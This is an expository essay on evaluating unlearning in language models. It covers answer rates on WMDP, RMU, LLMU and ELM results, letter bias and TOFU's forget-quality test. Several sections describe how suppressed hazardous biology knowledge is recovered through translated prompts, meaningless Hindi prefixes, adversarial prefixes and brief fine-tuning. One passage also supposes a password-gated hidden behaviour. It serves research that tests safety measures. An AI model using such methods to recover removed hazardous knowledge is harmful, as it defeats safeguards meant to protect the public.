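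Makovska and Fletcher found that versions of a model from early in training often still repeated the narrative, while later versions often avoided it mainly by producing broken text. The most useful versions came in between. Even among the versions they selected, 13.6% of replies to direct questions about the NATO narrative were degraded, compared with 3.5% for a narrative about the United States and Taiwan.

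A model with a high SCE can still be damaged elsewhere. A version of TAIDE-Gemma, one of the four models, had a perfect SCE of 1.000 on the Taiwan narrative, and its accuracy on a small set of MMLU questions fell by only 1.3 points. But its perplexity on retained answers, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing between at each step, rose from about 2 to 220. Makovska and Fletcher report this kind of drift separately.

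They also treat refusals separately. A model that politely declined every question would produce no repetitions or broken text, so it would get an SCE of 1, although they regard refusal as a failure. The score also can't distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it. They interpret their results as a change in how the models explain events, and don't claim to have erased the narratives. When they replaced the countries' names with letters, the models occasionally supplied the real names along with the narrative. For the NATO narrative, this happened in none of 27,720 replies before unlearning and in 43 afterwards.

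## Disrupted answer format: when the model stops naming an option

A model that responds to a four-option question with a row of line breaks gets no credit under output scoring, even if it has retained the relevant knowledge. An evaluator who reports only overall accuracy can therefore mistake a failure to name an option for a loss of knowledge.

### Separating the answer rate from accuracy

Let *r* be the answer rate and *a*_ans the accuracy on questions where the model names an option. If all other replies earn nothing, overall accuracy is

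$$a = r \times a_{\mathrm{ans}}$$

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) reported both overall accuracy, *a*, and accuracy on answered questions, *a*_ans, so dividing *a* by *a*_ans gives the answer rate. They tested RMU and an older method, LLMU, on Zephyr-7B and Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the WMDP biology questions, Zephyr with LLMU scored 18.5% overall but 68.9% when it answered, so it answered about 27% of the questions. Llama with LLMU scored 3.0% overall and 59.4% when it answered, so it answered only about 5% of the questions, or about 64 of 1,273.

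A fairer comparison with the 25% target gives the unanswered questions the score of a guesser:

$$a_{\mathrm{credited}} = r\,a_{\mathrm{ans}} + 0.25\,(1 - r)$$

The last two columns of the table are calculated from Doshi and Stickland's figures.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when answering | Answer rate | Accuracy with 25% credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 66.3% | 66.5% | 99.7% | 66.4% |
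| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5% | 68.9% | 26.9% | 36.8% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% | 39.1% | 37.3% | 30.3% |
| Llama, original | 71.0% | 71.0% | 100% | 71.0% |
| Llama, LLMU | 3.0% | 59.4% | 5.1% | 26.7% |
| Llama, RMU | 10.8% | 29.6% | 36.5% | 26.7% |

With the credit, accuracy rises to about 37% for Zephyr with LLMU, well above the range for guessing, but only to about 30% for Zephyr with RMU. LLMU seems to have mostly stopped Zephyr from naming an option, while leaving its choices accurate when it did name one. RMU seems to have both stopped it from answering and made many of its remaining answers wrong, which fits a method that disturbs the model's internal state.

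Both Llama models have a credited score of 26.7%, within the range for guessing, but for different reasons. With RMU, Llama answered over a third of the questions and did little better than chance on them. With LLMU, it answered only 64 questions, so its 59.4% accuracy on them barely raises the total. That accuracy is more than six standard errors above chance, which is clear evidence of knowledge that the credited score doesn't show.

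Accuracy when answering can also mislead, because it covers only the questions the model answered, which may be easier or less like the forget set than the rest. Zephyr with LLMU scored slightly higher on the 27% of questions it answered than the original Zephyr did on the whole test, which would be odd if the two sets of questions were equally hard and unlearning had removed any knowledge. The right comparison is with the original model's accuracy on the same 340 or so questions, which Doshi and Stickland do not report. If the original got 90% of those right, LLMU would have lowered accuracy substantially even on the questions the model still answered.

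Their selection of models also favoured low answer rates. They tried training settings and saved versions until they found one that scored below 20% on the forget-set questions, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. A model that had lost the knowledge but still named an option every time would score about 25%, so they would have rejected it. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the Zephyr model with RMU on WMDP was the one Li and colleagues had published, and it answered only 37% of the questions.

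### What LLMU trains a model to do

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, designed LLMU mainly to stop unwanted replies. Each training update combines three losses:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fgt}} - \epsilon_2\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rdn}} - \epsilon_3\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{nor}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights, and the numbers *ε* set how much each loss counts. The first loss is gradient ascent on the unwanted reply. The second trains the model to answer the same prompt with replies taken from unrelated questions. The third keeps the model's predictions on ordinary prompts close to those of the original model. Doshi and Stickland's data was running text without questions and answers, so they left out the second loss.

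Yao and colleagues assumed that a developer has examples of bad replies but no good ones. Such data doesn't include what the model should write instead, so they accepted nonsense as the best available result. In their test on Llama 2, the share of harmful replies to harmful prompts fell from 54% to 1%, and the new replies were mostly blank space or meaningless strings. They also wrote that they were not trying to match a model retrained without the data. A low answer rate on forget-set questions is therefore close to the method's intended result.

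They also noticed that if the ordinary prompts and the forget-set prompts differ in format, for example chat in one set and book text in the other, the model can learn to choose what to write from the format alone, and so "does not truly unlearn the concept". An evaluator who tested such a model only in the forget-set format would see broken replies on every question and could easily attribute them to lost knowledge.

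Li and colleagues' own LLMU version of Zephyr could no longer hold a conversation but still scored 59.5% in biology under letter scoring. That score comes from a different training run, so it can't be carried over, but it suggests that 25% may be too little credit for the questions an LLMU model leaves unanswered.

### Worked examples, rephrased questions and ordinary web text

Doshi and Stickland next tried to get the models to answer by changing the prompt. In five-shot tests, they put five solved multiple-choice questions from an unrelated subject, such as law or marketing, before the real one. In other tests, they translated the question, placed irrelevant text before it, or reworded it, for instance as a poem or without technical terms. For each model, they reported the test that gave the highest overall accuracy. The arrows below go from the result with the original question to the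 result on that test, and the answer rates and credited scores again come from dividing their figures.

| Model | Most effective test | Overall accuracy | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy with 25% credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | Bengali translation | 18.5% → 25.4% | 27% → 76% | 68.9% → 33.3% | 36.8% → 31.3% |
| Zephyr, RMU | Hindi translation | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 39.1% → 32.1% | 30.3% → 31.5% |
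| Llama, LLMU | Hindi translation | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59.4% → 48.6% | 26.7% → 43.2% |
| Llama, RMU | Five elementary mathematics questions | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% | 26.7% → 28.8% |

Doshi and Stickland present these as gains of between 37% and 1,150%, but most of the change comes from the models naming an option more often. Zephyr with RMU doubled its overall accuracy in Hindi, but its credited score rose by about one point. Zephyr with LLMU did worse in Bengali once unanswered questions get credit, perhaps because Zephyr reads Bengali poorly. The figures for the RMU models are also the best of about 40 tests, so luck alone could explain a gain of a point or two.

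The real recovery occurred in Llama with LLMU. Translating the questions into Hindi raised its credited score by more than 16 points, or about 210 questions, without adding any information about biology.

A second experiment gives similar evidence without any translation. Doshi and Stickland trained models to forget biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles, and tested them on the biology and medicine subjects in MMLU. Five solved questions on college chemistry raised the accuracy of the LLMU version of Llama from 11.7% to 39.6%, and its answer rate from roughly 20% to 62%. Assuming its earlier answers stayed the same, it got about two thirds of the newly answered questions right, close to the original model's 69.6% on the full set. For this model at least, the questions it had left unanswered do not look much harder than the rest.

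Finally, Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the unlearned models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. After 1,000 training steps, the Zephyr models unlearned with LLMU and RMU scored 66.2% and 65.7% on the WMDP biology questions, against 66.3% originally. The Llama models scored 72.7% and 72.0%, slightly above the original 71.0%. In most cases, 100 steps were enough. Repairing the answer format alone couldn't produce these scores, since a model that always names an option but guesses gets 25%. Doshi and Stickland concluded that the methods teach the model a filter that blocks answers, and that the information stays in the weights. But general web pages contain some biology, so more carefully controlled data is needed to rule out that the models relearned the answers.

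### Whether the letters knew more than the replies

If a model knows the answer but fails to write it, letter scoring should find more correct answers than output scoring. Jang, Hossain and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, which covers eight unlearning methods. They counted a reply as correctly formatted only if its first token was A, B, C or D, and in their main comparison they gave every other reply a score of 25%.

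They used the same published RMU version of Zephyr and found almost the same pattern. On the unmodified questions, 36.9% of its answers had the right format, and 38.7% of those were correct, for an overall accuracy of 14.3%. Giving the other answers a quarter credit each raises this to 30.1%, close to the 30.2% from letter scoring.

Jang and colleagues take this close agreement, which they also found for most other methods, as a sign that the answer format was not masking the models' knowledge. Part of the agreement is automatic, because output scoring and letter scoring record the same letter whenever the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is one of the four letters. The two can differ only on questions where the model names no option, so nearly all the evidence comes from those questions.

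RMU left 803 such questions, and letter scoring got 25.2% of them right. This is almost exactly chance, so the most probable letter showed no sign of remaining knowledge on these questions. The result also supports giving this particular model a quarter credit for each of them. On 100 ordinary MMLU questions, the same model named an option 95% of the time, so its failure to name one was largely confined to the forgotten subject.

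The result also changes how to interpret the Hindi gain, which came from the model answering more often. When Jang and colleagues translated the questions into Hindi, in two versions, the RMU model's answer rate rose from 37% to about 51%, but its letter accuracy was 28.0% in one version and 30.1% in the other, no better than in English.

Still, if the model both picks the wrong letters and fails to give the answers in its written replies, that is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. RMU's disturbance of the early layers can ruin both at once, and Łucki and colleagues undid its effect without changing any weights.

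### ELM, which kept the format

A model can also score near chance while it goes on answering normally. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, introduced Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) partly because RMU models write gibberish. ELM trains the model to write about the forgotten subject as a novice would. The original model supplies the target itself, by predicting each token after an introduction that presents the writer as a novice, *c*₊, and after one that presents the writer as an expert, *c*₋:

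$$P_{\mathrm{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

*η* sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the original model is split evenly between "glass" and "a" as the next word about Ilse Varnholt's first instrument. As an expert, it gives "glass" a probability of 0.8 and "a" 0.2, and as a novice, it gives the reverse. With *η* at 1, the formula multiplies the original probability of "glass" by a quarter and that of "a" by four, which leaves "glass" at about 6% after rescaling. Training then fits the model to this target through small additions to the weights of its early layers. For smaller models, a further loss keeps the writing fluent.

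Gandikota and colleagues reported that ELM lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.7%, and on MMLU from 58.5% to 56.6%. When they trained without the fluency term in the loss, the biology score was slightly lower, at 27.6%, and the model wrote gibberish about biology. Linear probes on the model trained with the full loss did about as well as guessing. ELM looked at least as thorough as RMU by both the near-random criterion and the extra check that the WMDP team had proposed.

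Jang and colleagues found that the ELM version of Zephyr kept the right format in 90% of its answers, averaged over their reworded questions, and still scored about 30%. Format therefore can't account for its low score. When they put a passage of meaningless Hindi text before each English question, overall accuracy rose to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model, and letter accuracy rose from 30.2% to 57.1%. The passage contained no biology, so the weights must have held the answers to several hundred questions that the model had been answering incorrectly but in the right format.

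(One line of their results needs care. For ELM on the unmodified questions, they list an answer rate of 94.0% and accuracy when answering of 30.5%, which multiply to 28.6%, but they give overall accuracy as 18.3%. All the other figures in that line are identical to those for the Vietnamese translation, so somebody may have copied them by mistake. If 18.3% is right, the model probably answered only about 60% of the questions as originally worded.)

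English and Latin filler also raised overall accuracy, but only to about 39%. The Hindi passage also worked on ELM versions of three other models. Letter accuracy rose from 28.9% to 47.2% on Mistral-7B and from 34.5% to 59.2% on Llama-3-8B. The passage had no effect on RMU models. Gandikota and colleagues had acknowledged that they evaluated ELM only in English and that a model could keep harmful knowledge their measures didn't detect.

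### Two conclusions that pull apart

Jang and colleagues' conclusions are hard to reconcile. In their abstract, they write that RMU shows "robust unlearning" and that unlearned models are unlikely to hide knowledge through answer format. In their results, however, they write that RMU's higher accuracy on correctly formatted answers supports Doshi and Stickland's hypothesis of suppression at the output. They also conclude that formatting problems explain many reported recoveries better than retrieved knowledge does.

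The first and last of these claims about format can both be true. A low answer rate lowers overall accuracy below chance, so any prompt that restores the format appears to restore knowledge. This happened with the RMU models in Hindi. It doesn't follow that a model had correct answers that its letter choices failed to show, and the RMU models apparently didn't.

The evidence that RMU removed the knowledge is much weaker. Rewording the questions failed to recover the answers, and probes found nothing. But probes had also found nothing in ELM until the Hindi text was added, after which Jang and colleagues could read the answers from its activations. Fine-tuning the same published RMU model on web text brought its accuracy back to 65.7%.

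### When the scoring rules disagree

A model's accuracy at choosing letters can differ from its accuracy in written answers by more than Jang and colleagues' results suggest. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, re-examined the adversarial prefix that Łucki and colleagues had used to raise letter accuracy to 53.9%. When they marked the model's free-form answers instead, accuracy with the prefix was 26.3%. They argue that the prefix may raise multiple-choice scores without showing that the information is present. It could equally have restored the model's ability to choose the right letter but not its ability to write the answer.

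In another experiment, they searched for short additions to the prompt that would draw out the correct answer from Zephyr and its RMU and NPO versions. They defined success in three ways:

- When the correct letter only had to beat the other three letters, unlearning made little difference.
- When it had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, both methods cut the success rate heavily.
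- When the model had to write out the text of the answer, RMU lowered the success rate and NPO raised it above the original model's.

The results of the first two tests differ because the model stopped answering in the expected format. The correct letter could still be more probable than the other three, but some other token had become more probable than all four. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators report results for several formats side by side, because a model that can still produce the information in one of them has not unlearned it.

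Adding an "I don't know" option can show that a model is reluctant to answer. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth choice to the WMDP biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and ranked the options by the probability of their text. The original model chose it on 12.4% of the questions, the RMU model on 62.5% and the NPO model on 94.2%. If those choices count as wrong, the NPO model can score at most about 6%. If each earns a quarter credit, it scores near 25%. *Leak@k* also presents NPO's masked and garbled replies as proof that the method effectively removes the knowledge. Those replies are better evidence that the model has stopped answering, because the NPO model that Łucki and colleagues tested regained part of its lost accuracy after fine-tuning on only ten retain-set examples.

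### A bonus for the letter A

Under letter scoring, the model names an option every time, but its accuracy can still understate what it knows. Language models often favour certain letters regardless of what the options say. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes most of this bias to the letters themselves, and a smaller, less regular part to the positions of the options. If unlearning greatly strengthened such a preference, accuracy could fall to 25% even if the knowledge remained.

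Suppose a model still scores the four instruments correctly (4 for the glass harmonica, 2 for the oboe, 1 for the viola and 0.5 for the harp), but unlearning has added 6 to the score of whichever option is listed at A. The table gives the resulting logits for four orderings of the same question, each shifted one place from the last.

| Order of options (A, B, C, D) | A | B | C | D | Letter recorded |
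|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viola, oboe, glass harmonica, harp | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | A (wrong) |
| Harp, viola, oboe, glass harmonica | 6.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | A (wrong) |
| Glass harmonica, harp, viola, oboe | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | A (right) |
| Oboe, glass harmonica, harp, viola | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | A (wrong) |

The model picks A every time, so it would score 25% on a balanced answer key and meet the near-random criterion as Liu and colleagues apply it. Asking in all four orders doesn't help if the evaluator only counts the picks.

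The knowledge appears when the evaluator averages the logits for each instrument instead. Write *c*ᵢ for the score that option *i* gets for its content and *b*ⱼ for the bonus attached to letter *j*. Over the four orders, each option stands once at every letter, so its average is

$$\bar{z}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j}(c_i + b_j) = c_i + \bar{b}$$

The average bonus is 6/4, or 1.5, for every option, so it can't affect their ranking. The glass harmonica averages 5.5, the oboe 3.5, the viola 2.5 and the harp 2, so the correct answer, the glass harmonica, leads on a question that the model got wrong in three of the four orders. Averaging wouldn't help a model with no knowledge of Varnholt, because its content scores would favour the right instrument only by luck.

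PriDe, the correction that *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* proposes, works on the same principle. It estimates the model's standing preference for each letter and separates that from the prediction, without needing the correct answers. Another check is to read the model's written answer. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), research on this bias had examined only the first token of the reply, and the written answer may be less sensitive to the order of the options.

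Averaging over answer orders cancels the bonus completely only if the bonus is the same in every order. A preference that changes with the question's wording would cancel less completely, and averaging would recover nothing if the damage had scrambled the content scores. Averaging could still be worth trying on the 803 questions where the RMU model named no option. Jang and colleagues recorded which letter ranked first on those questions, but chance accuracy for that letter doesn't rule out that the content scores rank the options correctly.

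## Invented authors and the retrained reference

The 25% target assumes that a model without the knowledge would guess at random. Checking this requires a second model that lacks the knowledge but otherwise matches the one under test. For hazardous biology, making that model would mean repeating all of pretraining without the hazardous documents. TOFU uses invented authors, who don't appear in the pretraining data, so that fine-tuning alone can produce the second model.

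Maini and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a base model on all 200 authors and another copy on only the authors to be retained. The second copy is the retrained reference, which shows how a model scores when it has never been trained on the authors to be forgotten. Training it took five passes through a few thousand short answers.

A model that knows nothing about the invented authors still scores above zero on a simple measure of overlap such as ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's reply. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.36 before it had seen any of the authors, probably because the answers repeat much of the question. After fine-tuning on the authors, it scored 0.98.

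### The truth ratio

A model trained on one exact sentence gives that sentence an inflated probability. TOFU therefore tests a paraphrase of the correct answer and compares it with five false answers that keep the wording and change the fact. For a question about the genre of an invented author, Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrase ends in "Historical Fiction" and a false answer ends in "Romance". GPT-4 wrote both kinds. The truth ratio is

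$$R_{\mathrm{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here *q* is the question, *ã* the paraphrase, *â*ᵢ a false answer, and the bars denote the number of tokens, so each probability is corrected for length. A ratio below 1 means the model gives the paraphrase a higher probability than the false answers, on average.

The question about Ilse Varnholt's first instrument can serve as an example, with invented values. A model that learned her biography assigns 0.8 to the correct sentence, 0.4 to one false sentence and 0.1 to each of the other four. The false sentences average 0.16, so the ratio is 0.2. A model that was not trained on the biography assigns 0.4 to the correct sentence and 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 to the false ones. The false sentences now average 0.48, so the ratio is 1.2.

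The formula above is given as printed, but Liu and colleagues confirmed with TOFU's designers that the numerator should be a geometric mean (here, the fifth root of the product). The benchmark's code already uses the geometric mean. Using it in the example lowers the first ratio from 0.20 to 0.16 and barely affects the second.

### Forget quality

TOFU calculates the truth ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained reference, and asks whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test answers this with the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

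$$D = \sup_x \left| F_U(x) - F_R(x) \right|$$

*F*_U(*x*) is the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most *x*, and *F*_R(*x*) is the same share for the reference. Suppose the unlearned model's ratios on five questions are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, and the reference's are 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. At *x* = 0.7, three of the unlearned model's five ratios are at most *x*, compared with one of the reference's. The gap between the two shares is 0.4, and no other value of *x* gives a larger one.

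Forget quality is the *p*-value of this test, roughly the probability of a gap at least this large if both models' ratios came from one distribution. With *n* questions for each model, the formula in the TOFU paper rearranges to

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

with a ceiling of 1. For the five questions, *p* is about 0.9, so the test has found no difference. The same gap on 40 questions gives a *p*-value of about 0.003.

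TOFU's own criterion for forgetting is this *p*-value. It is not multiple-choice accuracy, and 25% plays no part in it.

A high *p*-value means only that the test did not detect a difference between the models. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) counts any value above 0.05 as successful unlearning, which is much easier to achieve on a small forget set. The gap has to reach about 0.30 before the *p*-value drops below 0.05 with the 40 questions about 2 authors, but only 0.10 with the 400 questions about 20 authors.

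The four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried failed even the lenient version. When the task was to forget 2 authors, *p* never exceeded 0.01 for Llama-2-7B or 0.001 for Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model. Some runs on 10 authors reached high forget quality, but the models lost much of their utility. When asked about one author's future plans, a Llama model partway through unlearning began a sentence about a book series and then repeated the word "running".

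Forget quality also changes substantially when the original answer replaces the paraphrase in the comparison, according to *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025). *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) still uses the test to compare its unlearned model with a retrained reference, based on a single TOFU run.

### Ignorant models that score differently

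Maini and colleagues checked the test on models when they already knew what each had learned. They first compared two retrained references, trained on different numbers of authors, on forgotten authors that neither had seen. The *p*-values were between 0.77 and 0.99, so the test correctly found no significant difference. The table gives the *p*-values for comparisons between other versions of Llama-2-7B and the reference.

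| Authors forgotten | Trained on all the authors | Never trained on TOFU | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.0031 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 10 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0297 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.165 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The middle column is surprising. Neither the base model nor the retrained reference was trained on the forgotten authors, and Maini and colleagues write that the test can't distinguish the two models. At the usual threshold of 0.05, however, it distinguishes them in two of the three cases. A likely reason is that the reference was trained on about 180 or more other invented authors and learned what such biographies usually contain. Two models that both lack a fact can therefore score differently, depending on what else they have learned.

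The random model has learned nothing, yet it is about as far from the reference as the model that has learned every answer. This fits poorly with the paper's warning that a model producing gibberish may match the reference by giving right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities. Some models damaged by gradient ascent did come close to the reference, but the random model's result suggests that a model can lack knowledge of the answers without giving right and wrong ones similar probabilities.

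*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) supports this. One of its two unlearning methods left many truth ratios close to 1, meaning that the model assigned about equal probability to true and false answers. The retrained model's ratios were more extreme, as were those of the other method, which achieved better forget quality. A truth ratio of 1 is the nearest equivalent in TOFU to a chance score on WMDP. A model that was never trained on facts about an author still assigns higher probability to some claims about that author than to others, and the claims it favors are sometimes true.

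### Turning invented facts into multiple choice

In the original benchmark, only the questions about real authors and general facts, which measure utility, have answer options. *GUARD* (2025) describes five candidate answers for each question, so a model with no preference among them should score 0.20. But the formula it prints has only the four wrong answers in the denominator, which would give that model 0.25.

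Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, made a multiple-choice test of 84 four-option questions from TOFU. Chance is 25%, but on so few questions a guesser could easily score anywhere from 16% to 34%. The researchers report that methods trained directly against the correct answer leak information in this format, because the model suppresses the right option unnaturally strongly and someone who can see the probabilities can exploit that.

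Their own method doesn't use the correct answer. It has the model write several replies to a forget-set question, picks one, favouring those that differ from the original model's reply, then fine-tunes the model on it and repeats. In the idealised version they analyse mathematically, the reward for differing reaches its maximum and stops varying. Maximising this difference is a reasonable aim for the task as they define it, keeping information out of replies, but it wouldn't necessarily reproduce the spread of guesses an ignorant model would make.

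*FictionalQA* (2025) was built to study memorisation, and its four-option questions are about invented events. After training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered some questions it had previously got wrong about held-out events. A few such changes would happen by luck, so these examples don't establish a net gain, but they show how poor options can make it easier to guess correctly without the relevant knowledge. One list contains "Lillian Abbott", "Lila Sorvino", "FlavorSync AI" and "Dr.". If the question asks for someone's full name, only the first two are plausible, and guessing between them would score 50% on average.

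Kaleem's experiment with invented people and their birth cities shows why a retrained reference is useful in such a test. The unlearned models' accuracy was close to chance, and only a comparison with models that were never taught the facts showed how differently the two groups treated the right answer.

### What a name gives away

TOFU's authors are fictitious, but their details are related. Maini and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to choose each name to suit the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth. One of the authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never read about him would almost certainly pick the right birthplace from Kuwait City, Lima, Oslo and Osaka. In one of the dataset's reference answers, the name Takashi Nakamura is even attributed to the author's birthplace, Tokyo.

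Suppose someone writes four options for each of the 20 questions about an author. If a model never trained on the author can infer 3 of the answers from the name and guesses the other 17 at random, it will average 3 + 17/4, or 7.25 correct answers, which is 36%. On a forget set of 20 such authors, a model with 25% accuracy would answer 45 fewer of the 400 questions correctly, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

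Unlearning that lowers accuracy to 25% on this test has therefore not restored ignorance. The model may have lost its ability to connect names with countries, which is damage to general knowledge, or it may still make that connection for unfamiliar names but not for Al-Kuwaiti's, in which case it is responding to his name in particular. An evaluator could avoid both mistakes by giving the retrained reference the same questions and using its score as the target.

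The other invented authors may provide further clues if they resemble the forgotten ones. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) treats the retrained reference as the gold standard but warns that information may leak into the comparison because GPT-4 wrote the dataset.

Yoon and colleagues make a similar point about written answers. A retrained model may give a partly correct reply, so a model that refuses everything moves further from the reference as its ROUGE score approaches zero. They add that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and only check whether the old answer has disappeared. *GROM* (2026) includes a forgetting score of this sort, which increases with lower ROUGE, lower answer probability and lower extraction strength (how much of an answer a model can complete when given its beginning). The ROUGE part reaches its maximum only when a reply has no overlap with the old answer,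 although Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 before it had learned about any of the invented authors.

### Forgetting the sentence and keeping the name

Comparing replies also reveals little about which part of an answer unlearning has affected. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, from February 2026, separates the wording of an answer from the fact in it. The study started from a Llama-2-7B chat model trained on all of TOFU and used gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB to make the model forget 10 authors.

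The researchers tested questions that ask for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact name. After enough unlearning, the models stopped producing the names. The researchers then fine-tuned them on one of two sets of harmless questions:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born
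- questions asking for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember

They measured how closely each set resembled the test questions and answers by counting the single-character edits, *d*, needed to turn one text into the other:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

"Harp" and "hard" differ by one edit in four characters, so their similarity is 0.75. The questions about different authors averaged 0.45, and those about the same authors 0.23.

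Training on the set with the similar wording restored far more. In one comparison, it restored 80% of the names in 23 steps, while training on the questions about the forgotten authors restored none after 47 steps, even though those questions contain the authors' names and some also give their birthplaces. The set with the similar wording contained neither, so the restored names must have come from the weights.

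To explain this, the study divides an answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" into template tokens, the stock phrasing that recurs across answers, and keyword tokens, the name itself. It then compares the average loss on each, where a higher loss means that the model finds the tokens less probable:

$$\mathrm{Loss\ ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{keyword}}}$$

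This ratio rose steadily during unlearning. The methods lowered the probability of the stock phrasing faster than that of the names, probably because many forget-set answers share that phrasing and unlearning each one makes it less likely.

This would explain why the model usually gave the correct name, with leakage of about 0.9, once the evaluator supplied the opening of the answer. The appendix that reports this doesn't name the unlearning method. The study's scores move in steps of a tenth, which suggests about ten questions, so 0.9 probably means nine correct names. The sample is small, but a model without the knowledge could hardly write even one such name exactly, whereas it could guess the answer to a four-option question a quarter of the time.

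Models trained to refuse, with DPO or with stock replies such as "I don't know", stopped giving the names sooner than models treated with gradient ascent or NPO. They also recovered faster and almost completely once the researchers trained them on similarly worded questions.

The study's remedy is to have GPT-4o reword the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. The loss ratio then settled near 1, and leakage with the supplied opening fell to 0.3 after 25 unlearning steps and to zero later. This is good evidence that varied wording makes the names harder to recover, but unlearning also badly damaged the models. On authors the models were meant to retain, ROUGE was 0.10 after ordinary unlearning and 0.41 with the reworded questions, compared with 0.36 for Llama-2-7B before training on any of the authors. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore reflect a general loss of knowledge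 about TOFU's authors.

### Applying this to WMDP

WMDP has no retrained reference. Models trained from scratch on filtered data are a rough substitute, but few teams can afford to train one for each model they want to apply unlearning to. Even with a reference, the comparison would cover only behaviour. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a model can match the reference's truth ratios while its weights remain far from the reference's.

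A method that succeeds on TOFU may fail on WMDP. A model learns about TOFU's invented authors in a brief round of fine-tuning, while it learns biology throughout pretraining, from many documents and in many wordings. Maini and colleagues list this difference among TOFU's limitations and say they accepted it to control what the model had seen.

The finding about wording seems to extend to real biology. In an appendix, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes using gradient ascent to make Zephyr-7B forget scientific papers, including a review of an enzyme involved in blood pressure. The model became much worse at answering questions about the review. The researchers then fine-tuned it on sentences from the review in which they replaced the answers with unrelated words, such as "stalactites" for the name of an enzyme family. After about 24 steps, the model answered nearly as well as it had originally.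 Fine-tuning on nonsense sentences modelled on the test questions had much less effect.

The altered sentences didn't contain the answers, so the model must have kept most of the answers. But the test covers only a few paragraphs of one paper, and some answers are ordinary biochemistry that a model could have learned elsewhere. A retrained reference would show how many questions an otherwise similar model could answer without having read the review. The reference matters less when the correct answer is almost impossible to guess, as with an invented author's full name. An evaluator could write WMDP-style questions that require a specific term instead of a letter, which would bring the score for pure guessing close to zero.

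## Bringing knowledge back: what recovery proves and what it does not

Łucki and colleagues restored hundreds of answers about hazardous biology by fine-tuning on ten harmless examples. Training can raise accuracy by supplying facts or by getting the model to use facts it already has. Experiments like this therefore rest on the inference that if the training material couldn't have supplied the answers, the weights must have held them already.

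Suppose a developer tries to make a model forget the first instruments of 200 composers, and its accuracy on four-option questions about them falls to 25%. An evaluator then trains the model on the correct answers for 150 of the composers and tests it on the other 50. Knowing one composer's first instrument doesn't help the model work out another's. If it gets 40 of the 50 right, when guessing would average 12 or 13, most of those answers must have come from knowledge that was already in the weights before the evaluator's training.

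If the model gets 12 right after further training, the evaluator learns much less. The weights may have lost the answers, or the training may have failed to undo whatever blocked them. For example, a developer could train a model to answer hazardous questions only when the prompt contains a secret password. If further training failed to remove that restriction, the weights would still hold every answer, but nobody could recover them without the password.

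### Training on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) turned this reasoning into a definition and a test. The definition applies to questions that nobody could answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *θ* the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method. The method has removed the information if

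$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

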